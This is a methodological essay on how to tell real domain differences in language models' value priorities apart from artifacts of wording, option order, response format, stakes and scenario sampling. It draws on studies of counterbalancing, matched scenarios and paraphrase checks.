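# Separating domain effects from wording, option-order and format artifacts in measurements of language model values

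## What a domain effect is and what can imitate one

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions in which two values conflict. For example, a nurse might ask whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth, or a manager might ask whether to report a colleague's mistake. Researchers test which value a model favours in such cases, and several have found that the result depends on the setting, so that a model might rank honesty higher in medicine than in business. Such a difference matters to a hospital or bank that plans to use the model. But the difference may also come from the test, because a model's answers change with the wording of a question, the order of the options and the answer format. Any of these can differ unintentionally between a set of medical questions and a set of business questions. Telling the two sources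 apart is a problem of experimental design, and psychologists and survey researchers worked out many of the methods for it long before language models existed.

### Value conflicts and the ways of posing them

A value conflict is a situation in which acting on one value means giving up some of another. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives the everyday example of lying to spare a friend's feelings, which trades honesty for kindness. Researchers write a conflict into a scenario, a short description of one situation, and ask the model what should happen. The value the model favours has priority in that conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* that a value priority is a relative ordering and shows only when values compete. A model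 that rates honesty and loyalty one at a time can call both very important, so the ratings don't show which it would give up.

Researchers can build a ranking of values from many conflicts, and the term value priority also covers that ranking. The simplest score is a win rate, the share of a value's conflicts in which the model chose that value. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the rejected one. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, converts these wins and losses into a ranking.

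A domain is the area of life or work in which a scenario takes place. In *Are We Aligned?*, for instance, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models about values such as privacy, fairness and safety in medical, banking, marketing and streaming contexts. They asked in several ways, having the models pick the five most important of twelve values, rate values in each context, settle conflicts between pairs of values, and rank software requirements that embodied the values.

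Studies of value conflicts mostly use one of four response formats. In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options. A choice with neutral options adds an answer such as "it depends". In a rating, the model gives a number. In an open answer, it replies in its own words, and a person or another model later codes the reply for the values it favours. *STONIC* (2026), a benchmark that presents the same situations to a model in several formats, keeps the results for each format separate because an average would not show which format produced a shift.

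### Surface factors, artifacts and domain effects

A surface factor is a feature of the question that should not change the answer: its wording, the order of the options, their labels (A and B, or 1 and 2) or the response format. An artifact is a difference in measured values that a surface factor produces. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classifies artifacts as failures of parallel-forms reliability, the requirement that two equivalent versions of a test give the same result. Besides adding noise, an artifact can change the direction of a result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which examines models after training on different mixtures of opinion text, reports that reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the measured change in most cases. Huang (2026) writes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that an apparent value difference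 is uninterpretable if an equivalent format would reverse it.

A domain effect is a difference in value priorities between domains that remains when researchers vary the surface factors. If a study scores many values at once, the effect appears as a change between domains in the gap between values' scores, such as those for honesty and loyalty. A model that rates every value higher in medicine by the same amount therefore shows no domain effect. If a study tests a single conflict and scores the share of honest choices, the effect is the difference between the percentages in two domains.

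To find out whether a gap remains, researchers use a crossed design, in which they combine every level of one factor with every level of the others. Two domains and two option orders give four cells, and adding two wordings gives eight. Researchers compare the cells to measure main effects and interactions. A main effect is the difference that one factor makes, averaged over the levels of the others. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The table shows three invented results for a conflict between honesty and loyalty, as percentages of honest choices.

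| Pattern | Medical, honest option first | Medical, honest option second | Business, honest option first | Business, honest option second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters, domain does not | 78 | 38 | 78 | 38 |
| Both matter, independently | 88 | 48 | 68 | 28 |
| Order matters in medicine only | 78 | 38 | 58 | 58 |

In the top row, order has a main effect of 40 points and domain has none. In the middle row, the medical figure is 20 points higher whichever option comes first, so this is a domain effect as far as option order is concerned. The bottom row shows an interaction between order and domain. Both domains average 58, but a researcher who always printed the honest option first would report that the model is 20 points more honest in medicine, and one who always printed it second would report that it is 20 points less honest there.

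### Three routes to a false domain effect

A study can report a domain effect that does not exist if a surface factor, such as wording, option order or format, is unevenly distributed across domains or affects answers more strongly in one domain than in another. The same error can occur if the study has too few scenarios to represent each domain.

Uneven distribution is the simplest to work through. Suppose a model favours honesty over loyalty in 70% of medical items and 50% of business items. Suppose also that its true rate, the one it would show if option order had no pull, is 58% in both. It gains 20 points when the honest option comes first and loses 20 when it comes second, so it chooses honesty 78% of the time in one order and 38% in the other. The honest option comes first in 80% of the medical items and in 30% of the business items. The expected scores are:

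- Medical: 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 38 = 70
- Business: 0.3 × 78 + 0.7 × 38 = 50

Option order has produced the whole gap. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

The arithmetic has a general form. Let v be the true rate in a domain, b the points that the honest option gains by coming first and loses by coming second, and q the share of items in which it comes first. The measured rate is v + b(2q − 1). If b is the same in both domains, the measured gap between them is

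(v_medical − v_business) + 2b(q_medical − q_business).

In the example, the left-hand term is zero and the right-hand term is 2 × 20 × 0.5, or 20 points. Option order needs to be balanced within each domain. If the honest option came first in 80% of medical items and 20% of business items, and the two sets were equally large, the study would have a 50–50 split overall but a false gap of 24 points. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, reports counterbalancing "across the full scenario set", which does not by itself rule out such a gap. It is safer to present each question in every option order equally often. This is counterbalancing in the strict sense, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

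A constant bias does not distort a comparison of domains if it affects them equally, because the term with b in the same formula drops out of the difference when q is equal in both. If the honest option had come first in 80% of the items in both domains, the model would have scored 70% in both, which is 12 points too high but leaves no gap. *CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced position in a similar way. It had 17 models choose among ten responses to a dilemma, each typical of one cultural region, and rotated the responses through the ten positions with a Latin square, an arrangement in which every option takes every position equally often. For nine of the ten regions, models chose the response disproportionately often when it came first. The Confucian Asian responses, for example, drew 15.6% of their selections from that position, where an even spread would give 10%. This bias did not distort the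 comparison between regions because each region's responses came first equally often.

This reasoning assumes that effects add up, but effects measured in percentages do not always do so. A model that already chooses honesty 95% of the time cannot gain another 20 points. Statisticians therefore often work with log-odds, an unbounded scale on which a shift of fixed size changes a rate near 50% a lot and a rate near 100% very little. Two factors that add up on one scale can interact on another, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains. For example, the true rates might be 88% in medicine and 62% in business, and option order might shift both by 3 units of log-odds in either direction, enough to turn an even choice into 95% or 5%. With perfect counterbalancing, the measured rates would be about 63% and 52%, so a 26-point difference would shrink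 to 11. A constant, balanced bias cannot create a gap between two equal rates, but a strong one can hide much of a real gap. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a change of scale can remove an interaction whose lines do not cross, but not one in which the order of the conditions flips. The bottom row of the table shows the second kind of interaction.

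A model's pull towards the first option sometimes differs between domains. Even if every domain has the honest option first in the same share q of items, the false gap is the difference between the two pulls multiplied by 2q − 1. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences by asking models to choose between two names, two numbers or two fictional cities. Every pair appeared in both orders under the same 50 phrasings, so a model with no positional bias would pick the first item half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 82% of the time for names and 63% for numbers. GPT-5 Mini picked it 51% of the time for names and 39% for cities, which is a pull towards the second item. Names and cities are not moral values, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in value studies. But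 they show that one model can have quite different positional biases for different content, and that a bias estimated in one domain is a poor correction for another.

On an additive scale, counterbalancing option order within each domain cancels order effects even when their sizes differ, because each gain in one order is matched by an equal loss in the other. Wording effects can't be cancelled this way because a wording has no reverse. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing politically neutral prompts: inserting a topic phrase into a fixed template, and having a language model write the whole prompt. Judges rated the replies of GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral. For requests for information about climate change, the average was −1.63 with templates, strongly towards climate urgency, and −0.39 with model-written prompts. For immigration,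 the averages were 0.00 and −0.02. A researcher using only the templates would therefore find the model 1.63 points more partisan on climate than on immigration, while one using only the model-written prompts would find a difference of 0.37. Chalkidis attributes most of the problem to the inserted phrases, which the model treated as claims that climate change is severe. Climate change and the war in Ukraine together accounted for 85% of the disagreement between methods under neutral prompts, so averaging over all topics would have understated the artifact's effect on those two.

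Psychometricians call the property that fails here measurement invariance. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as requiring that respondents with the same underlying trait have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to. The requirement carries over from groups to domains. A model with the same leaning in medicine and business should produce the same scores in both, but it will not if a phrase or an option's position affects its answers more in one domain than in the other.

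Using too few scenarios can produce a false domain effect even without surface bias, because scenarios within a domain differ a great deal. One medical case may involve a fatal diagnosis and another a late appointment. Suppose the rate of honest choices varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the two domains have the same true average. With five scenarios in each domain, the difference between the domain averages has a standard error of about 16 points, so roughly one such study in three would find a gap at least that large. With 50 scenarios in each, the standard error falls to 5 points. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes the same mistake in brain imaging, where many researchers compare small sets of highly variable pictures or words, though few would compare such small groups of people.

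Asking the same questions again does not solve this. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn against pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated answers to one item as independent evidence. They cite a survey-sampling formula in which the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per scenario and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. If ρ is 0.5, 500 answers from five scenarios, 100 from each, carry about as much information as ten independent answers. Huang accounted for this by basing the error margins on no more than 18 dilemmas, despite running 1.35 million trials. Zhang and colleagues wrote one scenario template for each combination of 12 value pairs and three domains, and a model then filled in the details to make five questions from each template. This places every value conflict in varied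 settings, but comparing domains on a single value pair would still mean comparing one template with another.

### When averaging hides a real difference

Pooling the domains and reporting one value ranking per model can be as wrong as taking a domain gap at face value. If a model favours honesty in 80% of medical items and 36% of business items, the average over equal numbers of each is 58%, which describes its behaviour in neither domain. In Lee's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose hedonism, the value of pleasure and gratification, in 28.2% of its conflicts overall but in 49.4% of those in healthcare, where it ranked sixth of ten values instead of ninth. The models wrote their own dilemmas, however, so part of this rise may be an artifact.

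*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also gives direct evidence that changes of context can affect a model's preferences more than changes of wording. In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared pairs of countries in several contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay, with option order balanced. Paraphrasing the instructions changed its preferences far less than changing the context did. The paraphrase test covered only one model, and preferences between countries are quite different from value priorities in medicine or family life. Even so, averaging over those contexts would have removed the larger of the two effects.

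A pooled score also depends on how many items each domain contributes. Sühr and colleagues point to MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, which has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A model that scored 80% in law and 40% in chemistry would average 74% over those questions, but 60% if the two subjects counted equally. Likewise, a value benchmark with many business scenarios and few family ones gives business more weight. Didenko and colleagues found that scores on their cultural value scales could shift by more than a fifth of the scale with changes in topic, role, language or sampling settings, while the ranking of the models stayed stable. They recommend publishing the mix of domains alongside any score.

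## Writing scenarios that differ in domain and little else

If a researcher takes medical questions from one source and business questions from another, the two sets differ in many ways besides domain, such as the values in conflict, the potential harm and the people involved. The researcher can instead choose a conflict between values first and then write a scenario about it for each domain.

### From value pair to scenario

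The first step is to use the same value pairs in every domain, because how often a model favours a value depends on which value it conflicts with, and the common conflicts vary by domain. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second*, analysed 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. The most common conflict was between stability and growth in career advice, and between security and connection in friendship advice. Suppose a model favours security over growth 70% of the time and over connection 40% of the time, whatever the domain. If security conflicts with growth in 80% of career items and 20% of friendship items, and with connection in the rest, the model will favour security in 64% of career items and 46% of friendship items. This 18-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of conflicts.

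Using the same value pairs in every domain prevents this. Zhang and colleagues did so in their three domains. They took the values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides. They paired opposed values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

The next step is to write a skeleton, a description of the conflict that names no profession. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, built a benchmark for medicine, law, finance and national security from such templates. In one, someone asks a professional a direct question with an unwelcome answer. A patient asks whether he can go back to a physically demanding job, a client asks about her chances at trial, a saver asks whether he can retire at 60, and an intelligence source asks whether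 the officer could really help if things went wrong. Where possible, the versions had the same relationship between the people, imbalance of information or authority, type of decision, underlying tension and stakes.

Each of those scenarios concerns a single value (honesty, autonomy or confidentiality). Measuring priorities requires a skeleton that sets two values against each other. One that sets candour against confidentiality might read: "A professional advises two adult siblings separately. The sister has told the professional something in confidence. The brother is about to spend £5,000 that he could not get back, and he asks whether there is anything he should know first. Knowing what the sister said would change his mind." The table sets this invented skeleton in three domains.

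| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Family doctor | Solicitor | Financial adviser |
| What the sister said | She has an inherited hearing condition | A neighbour has a claim to part of the family's land | The family firm is about to lose its main customer |
| What the brother will pay for | Training as a sound engineer | A workshop on the land | A larger share in the firm |
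| What he asks about | The family's medical history | Legal problems with the land | The firm's prospects |

The two options are the same in every domain: "Tell the brother what the sister said" and "Keep what the sister said in confidence". Each has seven words and no qualifications.

The scenarios still don't match exactly. A hearing condition is more private than a firm's loss of a customer, and it might threaten the brother's health as well as his savings. The doctor could also offer him a hearing test without revealing anything, and a model that answers in its own words may well suggest this. The writer should either give the solicitor and the adviser a similar option, such as searching the land records or checking the firm's accounts, or rule out such options in all three versions.

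Each value pair needs more than one skeleton, because a difference between domains might be specific to one story. A second skeleton for the same pair could involve a colleague's mistake instead of a sibling's secret, and a third could involve a reference for a job. If each skeleton appears in every domain, a story that happens to favour candour does so in all of them, and the effect cancels when researchers compare the versions. The models Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested scored 2.5 points lower on recognised exceptions to professional rules than on the rules themselves. When they left out one of their ten templates at a time, this difference ranged from 5.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The number of scenarios a study needs, not counting paraphrases of the same scenario, depends on how much the scenarios vary, which researchers can estimate from pilot data.

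### What changes along with the domain

When writers change a scenario's domain, the stakes are the most obvious thing they can change by accident. They tend to put lives at risk in medical scenarios and savings at risk in financial ones. Feelings and relationships can change too, since a nurse may know a frightened patient well, while a bank employee is often serving a stranger. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies the consequences, the emotional content and the closeness of the people within the same base dilemmas, and reports that models' preferences shift in response. All three features are morally relevant and also affect human moral judgment, so a model isn't making a mistake by responding to them. But a researcher who lets them vary with the domain can't attribute the result to the domain.

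Scenarios can also differ in the model's role and in the question asked. A medical item might ask the model to act as the doctor, while a family item asks it to advise a parent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses cases about reporting a crime and varies the crime's severity and how close the model is to the offender. Models gave substantially different answers when asked what would be morally right, what people would do, and what they themselves would do. Different answers to "What should the doctor do?" and "What would you do about your brother?" may therefore reflect the change in question rather than the change in domain.

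Option length and hedging are easier to overlook. A writer who wants to sound humane may offer "gently explain the diagnosis, making sure she has support" in medicine but "disclose the loss" in finance. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) describes a test for this problem that adds irrelevant detail to one option of a knowledge question, such as that Paris is known for its art and food, and checks whether the answer changes. According to *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that read both images and text treat length as a cue to confidence, especially when the options are hard to tell apart. That evidence comes from questions with correct answers. In a value conflict there may be no correct answer to counteract the bias, so it could well be stronger. Reusing the same options in every domain,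 as in the example above, avoids the problem. If the options have to mention domain details, the writer can at least match their length and firmness.

Scenarios can differ in what readers infer as well as in what the text states. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that people who learn one fact about a situation draw conclusions about others. They gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons, varied whether the text called it a democracy, and asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. Answers to all ten differed between the two versions, so those assumptions might have caused any difference in support for an attack. Similarly, the word "doctor" may lead a model to assume that somebody is seriously ill, even if the scenario mentions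 only £5,000.

Researchers can check for such assumptions with what Dafoe and colleagues call placebo tests. For a language model, they would ask in separate conversations how likely it is that someone will be physically hurt, whether the law requires disclosure, and how vulnerable the brother is. If the answers differ between domains, the scenarios need more detail, though adding it may not remove every difference. In the nuclear weapons experiment, stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region, wealth or religion. Telling people to think of the situation in general terms did little to reduce the differences. A long list of details can also make a scenario implausible.

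Two other remedies work less well for domains. Dafoe and colleagues had most success with stories in which chance decides the feature being studied, such as a lottery for childcare places, because readers can then infer almost nothing about the employer from the outcome, but a lottery can't plausibly decide whether a case is medical or legal. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model what the experiment varies and how the values are drawn. This makes sense for predicting how people would respond. In a study of the model's own priorities, it would reveal the comparison, and the model might then give matching answers that it would not give in ordinary use.

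### How much labels, role and stakes matter

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested three of these factors in a crossed design. They wrote eight versions of each of 18 scenario families, varying whether the profession was stated or implied, whether the role was decision-maker or adviser, and whether the stakes were high or low. Twelve models answered each of the 144 scenarios ten times in their own words.

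The score, which they call appropriateness, measures agreement with professional rules. They collected 24 documents, mostly codes of conduct, and derived from them what a professional should do in each scenario. Three language models then scored every response 1 if the recommended action matched the rule, 0.5 if it was hedged or matched only partly, and 0 if it conflicted with the rule. Each response received the median of the three scores. The table gives the averages over all 12 models.

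| Factor | Condition | Appropriateness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain label | Explicit | 89.1 |
| Domain label | Implicit | 88.1 |
| Role | Decision-maker | 89.0 |
| Role | Adviser | 88.1 |
| Stakes | High | 93.7 |
| Stakes | Low | 83.4 |

The facts of the case still showed which profession was involved in the implicit versions, so the one-point difference for the label means only that naming the profession added little, not that domain has no effect. A researcher can therefore probably leave out the word "doctor" without losing the medical setting. The role result is also reassuring, but both roles tested were professional ones, so it gives no information about a model that advises the patient.

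The effect of stakes was ten times that of the label. It stayed between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever judge supplied the scores, and between 7.1 and 12.3 points with any one scenario family left out. A gap this large can easily create a false difference between domains. If 80% of medical scenarios and 30% of financial ones had high stakes, and the two domains were otherwise identical, the average score would be 91.6% for medical scenarios and 86.5% for financial ones.

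Giving each domain the same proportion of high-stakes scenarios would remove that five-point gap, but the average combines much larger effects in opposite directions. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes, because it often left out information that seemed to have minor consequences. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.0% at high stakes and 92.5% at low stakes, and ten of the 12 models also scored lower at high stakes. Both patterns fit a tendency to disclose more as the situation gets more serious. If medical scenarios set candour against confidentiality, models would therefore appear to favour candour when all the scenarios were high-stakes and confidentiality when all were low-stakes.

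This is why stakes should vary within each domain. In the siblings example, the writer could put £200 at risk in one version and £50,000 in another, and use both sums in medicine, law and finance. Researchers can then compare the domains at each level of stakes and see whether the gap between them changes. Both versions need to stay on the same side of any legal threshold. A doctor may break a confidence to prevent serious harm, so if only the high-stakes version involved such harm, the applicable rule would change along with the stakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote their pairs to avoid this.

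They also report scores by domain and value for both the factorial experiment and a main set of 107 scenarios in which the profession was always explicit and the role was fixed. All figures are percentages.

| Domain | Autonomy, main | Confidentiality, main | Honesty, main | Autonomy, factorial | Confidentiality, factorial | Honesty, factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 96.7 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 92.1 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
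| Law | 96.4 | 94.3 | 99.1 | 88.4 | 99.1 | 84.0 |
| Medicine | 95.8 | 90.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| National security | 92.1 | 94.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 72.0 | 85.6 |

These scores measure how well a model follows each domain's rules, not which values it puts first. A model that scores 99% on honesty in both medicine and law may behave differently in each, because the rules differ, and a model that always put honesty first would lose points wherever the rules call for silence. The order of the domains also depends on the scenarios. National security has the lowest autonomy score in the main set but the second highest in the factorial experiment. The paper warns against comparing the two sets directly, because the second uses only selected scenarios and varies them. Ranking the domains from either set alone requires the same caution.

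Other limits affect individual figures more than the overall effect of stakes. No practising professional checked the rules or scenarios, the versions differed slightly in wording, and the judges agreed only moderately. For confidential information held by national security institutions, the combined judgments showed a gap of 78.3 points between high and low stakes, but one of the three judges found almost no gap.

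### Which differences belong to the domain

Scenarios matched across domains should still differ where professional duties differ. The codes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected treat honesty and confidentiality quite differently across professions. A doctor owes the patient full disclosure by default, but may withhold information temporarily if disclosure itself would cause serious harm. A lawyer's foremost duty is not to mislead the court, and the duty to volunteer unwelcome facts to the client is weaker. Legal confidentiality is close to absolute, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death or a fraud that uses the lawyer's services. Finance professionals owe confidentiality to their employer as well as the client, and money-laundering rules can require them to report a transaction once it looks suspicious.

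These duties are part of what makes a case medical, legal or financial. If a researcher rewrote all three versions of the sibling scenario to apply the same invented rule, the professional codes could no longer lead a model to answer differently, and the study would find no domain effect because its design had removed it. By contrast, a sum of £5,000, a frightened client or a long answer option can occur in any of the three domains, so these are nuisance differences when the study is measuring what the domain itself contributes.

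A workable test is whether a feature could change while the case remained a recognisable example of its domain. Stakes pass this test because a medical case can be minor or grave, but a lawyer's duty to the court does not.

The right choice of stakes also depends on the study's purpose. A hospital that wants to know how a model will treat its patients needs scenarios with the stakes those patients face, and an equal number of trivial and fatal cases would be misleading. A researcher who wants to know whether the model weighs candour differently in medicine needs stakes that are equal across domains. The difference between domains as people encounter them and the difference at equal stakes can have opposite signs. One dataset can supply both if stakes vary within each domain. The researcher reports the gap between domains at each level of stakes, then averages each domain's results across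 levels, weighted by how often each level occurs there in practice.

Psychologists have faced the same choice with human participants. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, Rottman and Young (2019) tested whether the amount of wrongdoing matters less for acts that people consider impure than for acts that cause harm. They used the same modifiers in both domains. For example, a person threw a small or large rock at a farm animal, or ate a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse. They matched the two sets for overall severity but not for how unusual the acts were, because unnaturalness is part of what people mean by impurity. Among 177 participants, the larger amount raised ratings of wrongness by 14.6 points out of 100 for harm and 4.2 for impurity, and a second experiment gave similar figures.

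Because the researchers matched the sets on overall wrongness, which was also what participants rated, they could no longer learn whether people condemn one domain more than the other. They could still learn whether dose matters more in one of them. That trade-off suited their question but would not suit every study. If researchers kept revising the scenarios in a value study until people split evenly between candour and confidentiality in every domain, they would remove any domain effect that people and models share.

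### Checking the match with raters

Raters should therefore judge the elements of the conflict, not how to resolve it. For the sibling scenario, they could rate how much the sister would lose if the professional spoke, how much the brother would lose if the professional stayed silent, how likely each loss is, and how realistic the story is. They should see the scenarios in mixed order, without knowing which versions belong together. Practising doctors, lawyers and advisers should separately check which duties apply, since lay raters may not know them.

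A statistical test that finds no difference is weak evidence of a match. In Rottman and Young's first experiment, the overall wrongness of the two domains differed by 3.4 points with a standard error of 6.8, and they concluded that the sets were well matched. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in one direction to 17 in the other, so the sets could still have differed considerably. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, say 5 points, and accept the match only if the whole interval falls within that margin. With few scenarios, the interval will usually be too wide to establish a match.

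Raters also need to confirm that the intended values are the ones in conflict. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option in their Reddit dilemmas. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92% of them. This shows that the labels seemed plausible to people who had already seen them, which is easier to achieve than having people name the same values independently.

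Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, used a much harder test. They asked people how closely a text resembled their own thoughts, measured the same people's values with a standard questionnaire, and checked whether those who held a value agreed more with texts carrying its label. In samples from two existing datasets, only 5% and 10% of items matched their labels. Of the responses GPT-4o wrote to express particular values, 11.25% succeeded. These figures are a good reason not to treat the writer's intention, or a model's label, as proof of what an item measures. They don't show that nine labels in ten are wrong for a study of conflicts, since a person can see that a choice involves loyalty without being especially loyal. This kind of check also requires many raters, about 46 for each item in the final benchmark.

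### Comparing matched skeletons with real dilemmas

Matched skeletons improve control but make scenarios less realistic. Few people who write to an adviser describe a tidy conflict between two values, and a skeleton that works in three professions may not be typical of any of them. Matching also limits which conflicts a study can include. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that some duties in national security, where the obligation is to an institution or a body of secret information, had no counterpart in medicine or law, so they had to write separate scenarios for those duties.

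Dilemmas collected from real life avoid these problems. Chen and colleagues used posts from forums for men's, women's, career and friendship advice, and grouped the 2,288 distinct values in them under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each chose between the two options in every post. All three favoured growth over connection overall. They also chose growth in a larger share of its conflicts with other values, and security in a smaller share, in career advice than in women's advice.

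Chen and colleagues calculated how often models chose a value over each of the other three and averaged the three rates equally, so the result can't be explained by security being paired with growth more often in one forum than in another. But the conflicts within each pair still differ between forums. Security against growth may mean a steady salary against a promotion in the career forum, and a safe home town against a move to the city in the women's forum. The posts also differ in stakes, in the people involved and in how the writer describes each option. The result is therefore good evidence that models' choices differ between these collections of posts, but not that career advice as a domain causes the difference.

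The statistical evidence is also moderate. The p-values for the two comparisons range from 0.004 to 0.04. Four values in six pairs of forums give 24 comparisons per model, and about one of those would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same posts.

A compromise is to select real dilemmas that share a conflict. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did something similar in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment on how chatbots affect people's values. Their 200 participants advised on a different real dilemma in each of three phases, while the underlying value conflict stayed the same. One post per domain would again be too few to compare domains. With a collection as large as the Reddit one, a researcher could pick many posts with the same value pair, have raters score their stakes and relationships,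 and compare domains among posts with similar scores. The posts would still differ in ways that nobody thought to rate, but the dilemmas would be real. If this comparison and a set of matched skeletons gave the same domain effect, neither artificial scenarios nor an unnoticed difference between forums would be likely to explain it.

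## Varying the wording

Even in a well-matched set of scenarios, the wording can favour one value. If the medical version of a conflict makes secrecy sound petty and the financial version makes it sound solemn, the model will appear more candid in medicine. Researchers guard against this by writing several versions of each scenario with the same facts and checking whether the gap between domains remains. Published estimates of the effect of wording vary widely. In one experiment, paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which a model chose an action by 99 percentage points, while another found average shifts of about two points.

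### Writing and checking paraphrases

A paraphrase changes the words of a scenario and keeps every fact that bears on the decision. It helps to list those facts first. For the invented scenario about two siblings, the list would say that the sister spoke in confidence, the brother is about to spend £5,000 that he could not get back, he asks a direct question, and the truth would change his mind. The list should also state who is speaking to the model, what question the model must answer, and how binding any instructions are. "Try to wait for approval" is not a paraphrase of "do not act without approval" because it is less binding.

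Single words can add or remove facts. "The sister told the doctor something in confidence" can become "what the sister told the doctor was confidential". But "the sister admitted something to the doctor" suggests that she did something wrong, and "the sister mentioned something to the doctor" omits the confidentiality. Adding an opinion can also change a model's judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

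Researchers often have a language model write the paraphrases, and models can soften harsh language. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts classified sentences before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. Of the formal or polite sentences, 87.1% stayed in their class, compared with 37.9% of the derogatory sentences and 15.6% of those that used taboo language. Family quarrels probably contain more harsh language than business disputes, so automatic paraphrasing could soften the quarrels more and create a false domain effect.

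Automatic checks catch some of these errors. A common check uses an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, to score how similar two prompts are. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 for its reworded prompts, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Three annotators also rated whether pairs of prompts set the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the human rating is more relevant because an embedding model can give a high similarity score to a sentence and its negation, which share nearly all their words.

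*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which keeps a paraphrase only if several model judges all rate it as equivalent, and adds an automatic test of whether one text implies the other. On about 1,250 pairs from four datasets, the procedure agreed with human annotators 92.4% to 98.0% of the time. However, those were mathematical and factual questions, for which tone hardly matters. The procedure might well accept a paraphrase that changes the tone, such as one that replaces "told" with "admitted".

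Human judgments about value content are noisy too. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two trained annotators checked 202 paraphrased value conflicts. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 on whether a scenario was believable and 0.53 on whether it suited the intended value. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians labeled which of four values each option in 50 clinical dilemmas promoted or violated. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 59% of the time, and most disagreements were about whether a value was involved.

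Concrete questions should work better than asking raters whether two versions are equivalent. A rater could read one version of the siblings scenario and answer questions based on the list of facts, such as whether the sister expected secrecy and whether the brother could recover the money. If raters who read different versions give different answers, the paraphrase has changed a fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a checklist to audit 100 rewritten dilemmas. Both reviewers found the core conflict intact in all of them, and 94% passed all five checks. The rest had small faults, such as a shift in tone.

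Interpreting the results requires two further comparisons. The first is to ask the same question again in the same words, because some models change their answers even then. The four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when asked again. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than repetition would produce. The second is to change the meaning of the scenario, for example by having the sister say that the doctor is free to tell her brother. If a model gives the same answer to this version as to every paraphrase, its consistency means little, because it is not taking the scenario into account.

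### Negation and point of view

Reframing also preserves the events in a scenario, but it changes the proposition that the model judges or the position from which it judges. Negation is the simplest case. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models to agree or disagree with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". These sentences are contraries in logic. A model that agrees with one should disagree with the other, but it can consistently disagree with both, because an act can be permissible without being required. With a paraphrase, a model that accepts one version should accept the other.

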